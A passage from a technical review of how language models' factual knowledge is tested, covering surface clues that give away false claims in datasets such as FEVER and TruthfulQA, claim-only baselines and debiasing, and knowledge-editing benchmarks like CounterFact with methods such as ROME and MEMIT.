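Both columns show how consistently the score falls as errors accumulate, and −1 is perfect. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the fall follows a straight line, while Kendall's measures only how well the score puts the answers in the right order. If there are no ties, a Kendall value of −0.70 means that 85% of pairs are in the right order, and −0.95 means 97.5%. Llama 3.3 70B was used in both kinds of test and did better in the pipeline (−0.94 against −0.86), so the advantage of pipelines doesn't come only from using a better language model.

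But the design favours pipelines, because each successive false answer changes more details, and a pipeline counts details. One question is from whom the United States won its independence. The first three false answers change dates and other details but still name Britain, and only the last replaces Britain with Spain. A judge that scored the first three highly and the last very low would be right about which answer gets the main point wrong, but its scores would correlate poorly with the number of errors.

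Some of the errors are also easy to spot without the reference answer. The mildest false version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence to August 5 but still says that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2".

To check the quality of the alterations, human experts wrote their own false answers to 20 of the questions, and two evaluators compared these with the program's without knowing which was which. In 82.5% of the 80 comparisons, the evaluators rated neither answer better. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so the result suggests little more than that the program isn't clearly worse than people at writing false answers.

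All the errors in this experiment make an answer worse, so the experiment can't show whether a judge also lowers its score for harmless changes, such as the correct rounding that misled models in NumPert. It also can't show whether a judge raises its score for empty additions. *Can We Trust the Judges?* cites earlier work in which adding phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores from some specialised checkers without changing the facts.

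## Clues that give false claims away without knowledge

If a tester makes every false claim by inserting "not" into a true one, a program can score close to 100% by checking for "not", without using any factual knowledge. The word is an artifact, a clue unrelated to the fact being tested. People and programs that alter true statements often leave artifacts by accident.

### Where the clues come from

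Negation is the easiest way to make a sentence false. FEVER's software discouraged annotators from adding "not", but many of them seem to have found other ways to say it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, looked for two-word phrases in FEVER's claims that tend to occur with one label. (Tal Schuster later worked on VitaminC as well.) These are some of the phrases that point to "refuted":

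| Phrase | Share refuted in training claims | Share refuted in development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

By comparison, only about 20% of all training claims have this label, according to the counts in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020). Other phrases, such as "at least one", point to "supported".

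In TruthfulQA, by contrast, negation is a clue that an answer is true. Namjoo and colleagues counted "nothing" in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones, and "no" in 195 true answers and 49 false ones.

Length can also give the answer away. HaluEval QA, a 2023 benchmark, pairs correct answers with false ones written by a language model. The false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The six-feature classifier that Namjoo and colleagues used on TruthfulQA separated the false answers from the correct ones with an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and the same six features gave an AUC of 0.971 on those.

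If a model writes only the false half of a dataset, that half will also contain the model's stock phrases. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that simple linguistic features are highly informative about whether a model wrote a text, although many of them depend on the model and the kind of text. A classifier may therefore appear to detect falsehoods when it has only learned to recognise the generator's style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier work, where fake news detectors mistook real news for fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Kadotani and colleagues reduce this problem by having the same model write both the true and the false sentences.

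Swapping words can produce awkward combinations. If a program replaces only the word "Netherlands" with "France", "born in the Netherlands" becomes "born in the France". To prevent such errors in HoVer, Jiang and colleagues had three people check whether each of BERT's word replacements was logical and grammatical, and kept those that at least two accepted. An altered detail can also contradict the rest of the sentence, as in an example from FACTOR where a couple divorces before marrying.

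### When most of the true answers are French

A model can spot false claims without knowing the facts, even when the claims are fluent, short and consistent, because some objects are more common in the true claims. Suppose a tester has facts about the native languages of 100 people, of whom 60 speak French, 20 English and 20 Italian. For each person, a program picks a false language from the other two, in proportion to how common they are among the true answers.

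Of the 60 French speakers, 30 get English and 30 get Italian. Of the 20 English speakers, 15 get French and 5 get Italian. Of the 20 Italian speakers, 15 get French and 5 get English.

| Language | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| English | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| Italian | 20 | 35 | 36% |

The rule "French is true, anything else is false" correctly labels 60 true claims and 70 false ones, or 65% of the 200 claims, without any knowledge of the people. If the program chose between the other two languages with equal probability, only 20 false claims would contain French, and the rule would correctly label 70% of the claims.

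A likelihood comparison has the same problem. A model that always assigns French the higher likelihood is right about the 60 French speakers and wrong about the 30 other people whose false language is French. On average, it gets half of the remaining 10 right by chance, so it again scores 65%.

The tester can balance the counts by exchanging languages between people, so that each language appears equally often in true and false claims. This works only if no object (here, a language) accounts for more than half of the items. Here, 60 people speak French and only 40 speak other languages, so the tester has to drop 20 French speakers, which leaves 80 facts.

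The tester can also keep all 100. Everyone who isn't a native French speaker gets French as the false language, while half the native French speakers get English and the other half Italian. The tester then weights each French speaker's pair of claims by two thirds. French then has weighted counts of 40 true and 40 false claims, and English and Italian each have 20 true and 20 false.

Neither solution removes clues that come from the subject and object together. A model can still guess that someone called Jean speaks French.

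### Judging FEVER's claims without the evidence

Researchers can estimate the combined effect of these clues with a claim-only baseline, a classifier that is given the claim but no evidence. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT as such a classifier on FEVER, and it predicted the right label for 61.7% of the development claims. Each of the three labels applies to a third of those claims, so always giving the same answer would score 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system at the time, was also given evidence but scored only 8 points higher than BERT.

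Some of BERT's success may come from knowledge, because it was trained on Wikipedia. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice. One version started with word representations learned from a large text collection, which contain some knowledge of the world, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random representations and scored 54.1%. Most of the simpler classifier's advantage over 33.3% therefore didn't depend on outside knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of BERT's higher score depended on such knowledge.

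*FEVEROUS* reports a much smaller effect. A BERT classifier that saw only the claim was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "supported". This is probably partly because of how annotators wrote the claims. They wrote three for each passage or table, and only the third was a mutation of an earlier one. The instructions specified whether the first claim should be supported or refuted, with equal numbers of each. Many of the refuted claims are therefore not negated versions of true ones.

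However, the two-point gap may understate the clues in FEVEROUS, because a weak clue can't change the best guess when one label is so common. Suppose a word raises the chance that a claim is refuted from 39% to 45% and lowers the chance that it is supported from 56% to 50%. The best guess is still "supported", so accuracy stays the same. Namjoo and colleagues use AUC as their main measure because accuracy can be misleading when the labels are unbalanced.

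In fact verification, a model shouldn't be able to judge a claim without the evidence. A test of parametric knowledge consists of judging claims alone, so its claim-only baseline has to be a classifier that can't know the facts. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3 4B, trained on TruthfulQA's answers without the questions, reached 83%. Some of that score probably comes from knowledge, because a model can recognise many true answers without seeing the question, but none of the six-feature classifier's 68.9% can.

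Such a simple classifier misses many clues, though. Its AUC on FEVER is only about 0.58, probably in part because its list of negations includes "not" and "never" but leaves out phrases like "failed to" and "refused to".

### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues also built a test in which the claim alone is no help. They took 239 pairs of claims and evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each. Every claim then appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. One example is about the basketball player Magic Johnson:

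| | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | "He spent his entire career playing for the Giants" |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | refuted | supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | supported | refuted |

The first claim and the first piece of evidence come from FEVER, and the second piece of evidence is invented. Any phrase in a claim, including "did not", now occurs equally often with both labels. A classifier that sees only the claim or only the evidence will score 50%. Two people labelled 285 of the 956 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

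Models trained on FEVER did much worse on the new pairs. The FEVER column covers only supported and refuted claims.

| Model | FEVER | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM (a simpler neural network) | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| ESIM, reweighted | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT, reweighted | 84.6% | 61.6% |

The models probably made some use of the evidence, although their scores of 56% to 59% look close to guessing. The results appear to cover only the three new pairs in each group of four. A model that judged by the claim alone and got the original pair right would get exactly one of the other three right, or 33%.

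BERT may also have scored lower because the invented evidence conflicted with what it could have learned from Wikipedia, such as that Johnson played for the Lakers. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since ESIM's score fell almost as much and ESIM started with much less knowledge of the world.

The last two rows show an attempt to make the models rely less on the clues. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight in training to examples that go against the usual pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised accuracy on the new pairs by about 3 points and lowered it on FEVER, where the clues still help.

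Later methods gained more. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs by 9.8 points, to about 66%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a small, weak model to find the clues, so nobody has to identify them in advance, and trains the main model to rely less on what the weak one has learned. With this method, BERT's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on the symmetric pairs but fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on FEVER. These methods are useful for training a better fact-checker, but a tester can't use them to find out what an existing model knows.

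### Clues that work without training

A classifier trained on a dataset can use any pattern in it, however arbitrary. A language model that only answers questions about the claims can't learn that "failed to" marks refuted claims in FEVER, or that "nothing" marks true answers in TruthfulQA, unless labelled claims from the dataset were in its training data or are included in the prompt as worked examples. A truth probe can learn these patterns too, because it is trained on labelled claims.

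Other clues need no training because each usually indicates the same answer, true or false. A model can reject a sentence that contradicts itself or is ungrammatical, and it can guess a person's language from their name. It may also prefer "French" because the word is common in the text it learned from.

A claim-only classifier can easily miss clues that depend on how parts of a claim relate. To notice that a divorce in 2009 can't follow a wedding in 2010, it would have to learn to compare the two dates, which is hard from a few hundred examples. A simple classifier's score of 50% is therefore good evidence that no obvious word or phrase gives the answer away, but much weaker evidence that a strong language model needs to know the facts to spot the false claims.

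One way to look for clues that the model itself might use is to show it two false versions of the same claim. Any consistent preference must then come from something other than truth. Catalán Gris and Gerdes did this with GPT-5.2, pairing rewritten contradictions of statements about syntax with plain negations. It chose the rewritten version 62.1% of the time when that came first and 42.1% when it came second. Averaged over both orders, this is close to 50%, so the model seems to have favoured whichever statement came first more than either style. (The paper's text instead reports a preference for plain negations, which doesn't fit the definition it gives for these figures.)

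Another way is to reverse the clues. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write pairs of answers in which the false one has the negation, hedging and greater length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. Their six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, got all 131 pairs in the final set wrong. They also trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models. The one for Llama 3.2 3B was right on 26.7% of the pairs, and the one for Phi 3.5 mini on 43.5%. After training on a version of TruthfulQA with most of the surface clues removed, these two scored 45.0% and 58.0%.

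These scores are a reason for caution about classifiers trained on a model's activations, but some of the errors may occur because the reversed sentences are sometimes hard to follow. An example in the prompt begins "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads", which is supposed to assert the myth. An automatic check flagged 40 of 111 false answers as possibly no longer stating the intended myth. The researchers kept these pairs after checking them against sources.

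### Does false text written by a model look false?

Recent work has found that a model's false answers differ from its true ones, most clearly in length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answers containing hallucinations (false content that a model produces unprompted) tend to be longer and to vary more in length. Simple length statistics often detected hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods did. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that describe chest X-rays, length predicted with an AUC of 0.782 whether an answer contained a hallucination. Hallucinations appeared in 34.6% of answers in the second-shortest fifth by length and 97.3% of those in the longest fifth.

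Much of this may simply be because longer answers have more chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with one claim contains an error 5% of the time and an answer with 20 claims 64% of the time, even if the false claims look just like the true ones. *HalluCXR* fits this explanation, because length was useless for narrow questions with uniformly short answers (AUC 0.449). We can therefore infer little from these results about single-sentence claims that a model has falsified on request.

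Namjoo and colleagues provide more direct evidence, as they also had Claude Opus 4.5 write true and false answers to ordinary factual questions, telling it not to consider negation, hedging or length. The six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA picked the true answer in 59.5% of the 131 pairs, which is only just distinguishable from guessing. Training on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA raised this to 67.9%, well above chance, so the answers differed in form despite the instructions. It is unclear why the cleaned data gave the better result, and the size of the effect is uncertain with so few pairs.

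The contradictions that Catalán Gris and Gerdes used are a counterexample, since simple classifiers couldn't separate them from the true statements. The two results are compatible because Claude wrote its answers from scratch, which leaves more room for differences in form than contradicting an existing sentence, and the researchers had reviewed the contradictions by hand.

Models may also rely on unreliable signs of falsehood. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) studied deceptive texts written by people and found that a Mistral model treated emotional tone, plausibility and personal expression as signs of truthfulness. If models judge altered facts in the same way, the tone of a false claim could affect whether they accept it, even when tone is unrelated to the label.

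### Remedies and their costs

Training a claim-only classifier is cheap, and every generated dataset should have one. If it scores well above chance, the tester still has to find out why. An association measure can point to the responsible words. FEVEROUS used normalised pointwise mutual information, or nPMI:

$$\text{nPMI}(w,l)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}}{-\log p(w,l)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of claims that contain the word $w$, $p(l)$ is the share with the label $l$, and $p(w,l)$ is the share with both. The result is 0 if the word and the label are unrelated, 1 if they occur only together, and −1 if they never occur together.

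In the example about languages, "French" occurs in 45% of the claims, half of all the claims are true, and 30% are true claims with "French". The nPMI between "French" and true claims is 0.24. Suppose "never" occurs in 2% of the claims in a balanced dataset, and 90% of those are false. "Never" is a much more reliable clue than "French", but its nPMI with false claims is only 0.15 because it occurs in so few claims. A tester should therefore not ignore a clue because its nPMI is low.

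FEVEROUS found no strong association between words and verdicts, but it found an nPMI of 0.23 between mutated claims and the label "refuted", about as strong as the clue from the word "French". The published dataset doesn't identify the mutated claims, so a classifier can't use this clue directly.

Schuster and colleagues used a related measure, local mutual information, which multiplies the logarithm in the numerator by $p(w,l)$. This favours frequent phrases, which have the most effect on a classifier. Neither measure finds contradictions or odd combinations of common words.

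A tester who has found a clue may be able to avoid it when writing the claims. Jiang and colleagues selected HoVer's negated two-article claims so that 60% of them contain no explicit negation word. Writing contrasting claims and evidence, as in the symmetric test set, is more thorough. But Schuster and colleagues considered it too expensive for a training set, and it works only when the test supplies evidence.

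A tester can remove the items with the strongest clues from a finished dataset. Adversarial filtering removes the items that a group of classifiers predicts most easily. It is biased against the model that supplies the representations, and it may also remove items that are easy to predict because the facts are well known. Namjoo and colleagues instead remove the pairs that most reinforce their six surface features, then restore any that do no harm. This reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the accuracy of a classifier using the six features from 68.9% to 52.2%. Adversarial filtering to the same size lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 58.1%. The comparison favours their method because it chooses which pairs to remove using the same six features as the classifier.

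Removing pairs also changes what the test covers. TruthfulQA kept only one of its ten politics questions and six of its 22 on superstitions, but all six on misinformation. The accuracy of 14 models on the cleaned set had a rank correlation of 0.915 with their accuracy on the full set. The average correlation for random subsets of the same size was 0.961, so the cleaning may have changed the ranking slightly more than shortening the test alone would.

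When claims come from several generators, one model's style is less likely to give the false ones away. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) combines claims from people, templates and language models. A mixture helps only if each generator contributes both true and false claims, since otherwise a classifier can learn several styles instead of one. Researchers can also train the claim-only classifier on one generator's claims and test it on another's. If it still does well, the clue isn't specific to one generator.

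People can find problems that these methods miss. *CLIPPER* (2025) reports a manual check of 52 claims that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about books, in pairs of one true and one false claim. The check found that 11.5% of the claims were invalid, often because a supposedly false claim was true. It also found that 15.4% of the claims referred to chapter numbers or quoted the book directly, which a model could use to work out where to look.

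Generating the claims cost about 7 cents each, or $1,330 for 19,000. Checking that many by hand would take more than 300 hours even at one minute per claim, so most audits cover only a sample. A careful reader can approve every claim and still miss that French appears more often in the true ones than in the false ones, because the pattern isn't visible in any single claim.

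## Knowledge-editing benchmarks

Knowledge editing means changing a trained model so that it outputs a new fact, usually by altering a small share of its weights. Developers hope to use it to correct outdated answers without retraining the whole model. To test an editing method, researchers need facts the model hasn't already learned, since otherwise a right answer may not come from the edit. False claims work well for this. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" after an edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

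True facts make the results harder to interpret. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first tested their editing method on 10,000 records from zsRE, a collection of factual questions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 22.2% of them correctly before any edit. Each record also includes an unrelated fact to check for damage. Accuracy on these facts was 24.2% before editing and stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards with all seven editing methods tested. Meng and colleagues concluded that randomly chosen facts reveal little damage because an edit is more likely to affect closely related facts, and they built CounterFact to test those.

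### What a CounterFact record contains

CounterFact contains 21,919 records covering about 34 relations. Each record pairs a true triple with a false object from the same relation. For example, the record for the French actress Danielle Darrieux pairs the triple (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French) with the false object English.

The edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Two paraphrase prompts reword it. Ten neighbour prompts are about other subjects for which the original answer, French, is also correct, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". Changing Darrieux's language should not change Montesquieu's. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because a model probably represents them much as it represents Darrieux, so an imprecise edit is likely to change the model's answers about them too. Further prompts have the model write freely about Darrieux.

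The efficacy score, ES, is the share of the $N$ records in which the edited model gives the false object $o^*$ a higher probability than the true object $o^c$ after the edit prompt $p$:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(P(o^*_i\mid p_i)>P(o^c_i\mid p_i)\big)$$

The paraphrase score, PS, is the same share for the paraphrase prompts. After the $M$ neighbour prompts $p'$, the true object should still win, so the neighbourhood score reverses the inequality:

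$$\text{NS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(P(o^c_j\mid p'_j)>P(o^*_j\mid p'_j)\big)$$

Suppose an edited model gives these probabilities (the numbers and the two paraphrases are invented):

| Prompt | French | English | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | 0.02 | 0.95 | yes |
| Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes |
| As a child, Danielle Darrieux spoke | 0.40 | 0.30 | no |
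| The native language of Montesquieu is | 0.70 | 0.10 | yes |

If seven of the other nine neighbours also pass, the record has an ES of 1, a PS of 0.5 and an NS of 0.8. Meng and colleagues average each score over all the records and then combine the three with a harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{ES}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{PS}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{NS}}}$$

For this record alone, $S$ would be 0.71, compared with an ordinary average of 0.77. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of the three scores, so perfect efficacy can't make up for damaged neighbours.

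### What the models knew before editing

On an unedited model, the efficacy score is the share of facts for which the model gives one false object a higher probability than the true one. It was 22.2% for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records (the match with its zsRE accuracy is a coincidence) and 16.3% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on 2,000. The models therefore preferred the true object in about 78% and 84% of records, where guessing would give 50%. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 56% and 67% of the facts. The neighbour prompts, which test other true facts, gave almost the same results, 78.1% and 83.0%.

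Later models do better. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that Llama 3 8B Instruct preferred the false object in only 7.6% of records. Some of this success may come from guessing based on how a name sounds ("Danielle Darrieux" sounds French), as with BERT on LAMA.

These figures also weaken the argument that a model can't already hold a false fact. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of records, and a perfect efficacy score includes those records.

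### How ROME edits a fact

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer of the model. They treat $W$ as a memory that returns a value when given a key.

ROME first records the vector that enters this matrix when the model reads the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. This is the key, $k_*$. It then searches for an output vector, $v_*$, that makes the model complete the edit prompt with "English" without changing much else about how it describes Darrieux. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

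$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it limits changes to other memories. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
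| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

All of these methods have nearly perfect efficacy, so efficacy alone doesn't distinguish them. MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, also switched nearly all the neighbours to the false object. ROME lowered the neighbourhood score by only 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J.

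Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that models store facts in these middle layers. But later work showed that edits to other layers often succeed just as well, as Singh (2026) notes in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*. A successful edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

### Neighbours that follow a mention of the edit

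ROME's side effects look much worse when the prompt mentions the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt first mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited claim in front of each neighbour prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows neighbourhood scores with and without this addition. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

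| | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact | CounterFact+ | GPT-J: CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, by 26 and 20 points, so a false sentence in the prompt is enough to cause errors about the next subject. The fair baseline for an edited model is therefore the unedited model on the same prompts. Against that baseline, ROME lowers GPT-J's score by 30 points on CounterFact+ but by only 4 on CounterFact. Limited fine-tuning does best on CounterFact+, though it does no better than the other methods on CounterFact.

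The added sentence names both Darrieux and English, so the scores don't show which one causes the extra errors. Either way, the problem could easily arise in practice, because an ordinary text about French actors might mention Darrieux before another person.

### When the edited model writes its own answer

Many later papers score an edit using teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the new answer after being given the correct earlier tokens. This prevents an early mistake from affecting later predictions. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give the example of asking who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The right answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". A model that predicts "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad" matches three of the five words and scores 60%, although on its own it would have written "Beyoncé is the writer".

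Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. For those that Llama 2 7B got wrong, they used six editing methods to insert the true answers. The edited models then wrote their answers freely, and another language model judged the answers. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work.

That comparison changes both the questions and the scoring. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to the same data, with 17 combinations of model and method:

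| Dataset | Teacher forcing | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| Their own questions | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the drop therefore comes from the scoring. But the results differed widely between methods. On CounterFact, ROME still succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, while GRACE fell from almost 100% to about 1%. Without GRACE and a related method, WISE, the average for free writing on CounterFact would be 78%. Yang and colleagues explain that models edited with these two methods often give the right answer and then continue with something false, which the judge marks as wrong.

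Accumulated edits are a more serious problem. After 1,000 successive edits to the same model, the average success rate was only about 10%.

### Asking the edited model for a verdict

An edited fact is useful for comparing tests of knowledge because the researcher knows exactly how it got into the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to a model in batches of 100 for *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), which has the same lead authors as the 2026 paper. They then asked the model whether each edited claim, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", was true or false.

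After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B completed 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts with the new object but labeled only 37.3% of the edited claims true. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. An edit can therefore make a model write "English" after Darrieux's name without making it label the claim true when the claim is presented in another form.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the test lacks some controls. Liu and colleagues don't report the edited models' verdicts on the original claims ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French") or on unrelated ones. If editing made a model more likely to answer "true" or "false" in general, its score would change too. One result suggests that such shifts happen. On MQuAKE, a dataset of linked facts, Qwen edited with EMMET wrote the new object only 38.2% of the time but labelled 74.1% of the edited claims true.

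The comparison also needs genuine facts, because models sometimes reject true claims that nobody has edited, as GPT-5.2 did with the statements about syntax. To show that edited knowledge is unusually shallow, a tester would have to find facts that Qwen learned in ordinary training and can state correctly when completing a sentence, then check how often it rejects them when asked whether they are true.

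### The negation test

Liu and colleagues also added "not" to the prompt. After an edit to make Darrieux's mother tongue English, the model reads "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and fails if it continues with "English". They conclude that all nine editing methods they tried collapse on all four datasets. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Normal prompt, MEMIT | Negated prompt, MEMIT | Negated prompt, all nine methods |
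|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 66.9–76.7% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.0–88.6% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 52.4–64.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 4.2–8.2% |

Each figure is the share of prompts that the model completed with the new object, so a high figure on the negated prompts means the model failed. The last row, Wiki-Counterfact, doesn't fit the conclusion, because the edited models gave the new object after 65% to 78% of the normal prompts but only 4% to 8% of the negated ones.

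The other rows are hard to interpret too. "Her mother language is not" has no single right ending, since "Spanish", "German" and "known" would all fit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that "English", at least, must be wrong after the edit. That is reasonable, but they don't report what Llama wrote before the edit. The unedited model might well have written "English" too, which is a natural and true ending for someone whose mother tongue is French.

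Testing negation on genuine facts would provide a second baseline and show whether the problem is specific to editing. Language models have made mistakes with negation since at least BERT, so Llama may also complete "The native language of Montesquieu is not" with "French". If it makes this mistake as often with genuine facts as with edited ones, the test reveals a weakness of the model rather than the edit.

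Liu and colleagues also report a looser measure, which counts a failure whenever the new object is more probable than the old one. The models fail on 76% to 81% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts by this measure. But a model that knows Darrieux spoke French, and understands "not", should prefer "English" after the negated prompt even before the edit. Without the probabilities from before the edit, we can't tell whether the edit created this preference or failed to reverse it.

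Their reverse experiment is more convincing. They edited the models with the negated claim ("is not English") and then used the normal prompt, which does have a sensible answer, French. The models still answered with the object that the edit had negated in 76% to 86% of CounterFact cases and 34% to 56% of Wiki-Counterfact cases.

The design of these editors makes such errors likely. They change how the model processes the last token of the subject's name, before it reaches "is" or "is not". Later layers can still take the "not" into account, but the editing procedure doesn't optimize for this.

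### Damage that the neighbourhood score misses

The neighbourhood score compares only two objects, so a model can change a great deal without changing the score. Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by varying a MEMIT setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B at each of five values of the setting, the highest 10,000 times the lowest.

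| Protection | Neighbourhood score | Most probable next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% |
| Strongest | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Usual setting | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| Weakest | 87.1% | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, the neighbourhood score is only 1.6 points lower than the unedited model's, but the most probable next token has changed for almost a quarter of the prompts. Some of these changes may be harmless, for example if the model now starts the same answer with a different word. The last column therefore probably overstates the loss of knowledge, while the neighbourhood score understates it.

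The corresponding check in zsRE has a more basic flaw. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3 answer 2,000 of the questions meant to test whether an edit leaves other knowledge alone. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset before any editing, so most of the questions tested whether the model had kept knowledge it had never shown. On the 67% where its answers disagreed, Llama still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens. Given "Massachusetts", a model can often guess "Institute of Technology" regardless of the question.

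### Benchmarks without negative cases

Some editors store each new fact separately instead of changing the model's weights. For every question, such a system must decide whether a stored fact applies or whether the model should answer from its own knowledge. Singh tested whether benchmarks reward this decision by trying every available action on 1,689 questions from the datasets CounterFact, MQuAKE and WikiUpdate. The system could recite the stored fact, reason from retrieved evidence, or let the model answer unaided.

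Letting the model answer unaided succeeded on 19 questions, and another action also succeeded on each of them. A system that always chose the best action would score 78.7%, the same as one that followed a fixed rule. This is because the correct answer to every question was the edited one, so the model's original knowledge was wrong by design.

Singh then removed the relevant stored fact for about half the questions, so for those questions the system should ignore whatever it retrieved. After this change, only the unaided answer was right on 52 questions, and perfect choices would have raised the score by 4.2 points. This supports the explanation, though Singh warns that deleting stored facts creates such cases artificially.

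Singh's claim that current benchmarks can't measure this decision at all is too broad. CounterFact's neighbour prompts are negative cases, because the edit about Darrieux shouldn't apply to Montesquieu, though Singh's 1,689 questions don't include any. In his separate results for Qwen2.5 7B, neighbourhood scores range from 41% for a system that retrieves the edited fact to 100% for WISE. But the neighbour prompts don't test other facts about the edited subject, so a method could change Darrieux's profession along with her language and still get a perfect neighbourhood score.

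### Consequences and other facts about the same subject

MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether an edited model's answers reflect what follows from the edit. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Each question requires a chain of facts, at least one of which has changed. In 277 of the 354 groups that Singh examined, exactly one fact in a chain of two or three had changed.

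Singh's system, which answers one step at a time, at first handled this mixture of changed and unchanged facts poorly. It scored 5.0%, compared with 22.5% for answering in one go, because it stopped whenever a step had no stored fact. When Singh let the model answer those steps from its own knowledge, the score rose to 47.5% on the same sample. MQuAKE therefore tests whether a system can recognize the steps within a question that no edit applies to, but not whether it can pick out whole questions that the edits leave unaffected.

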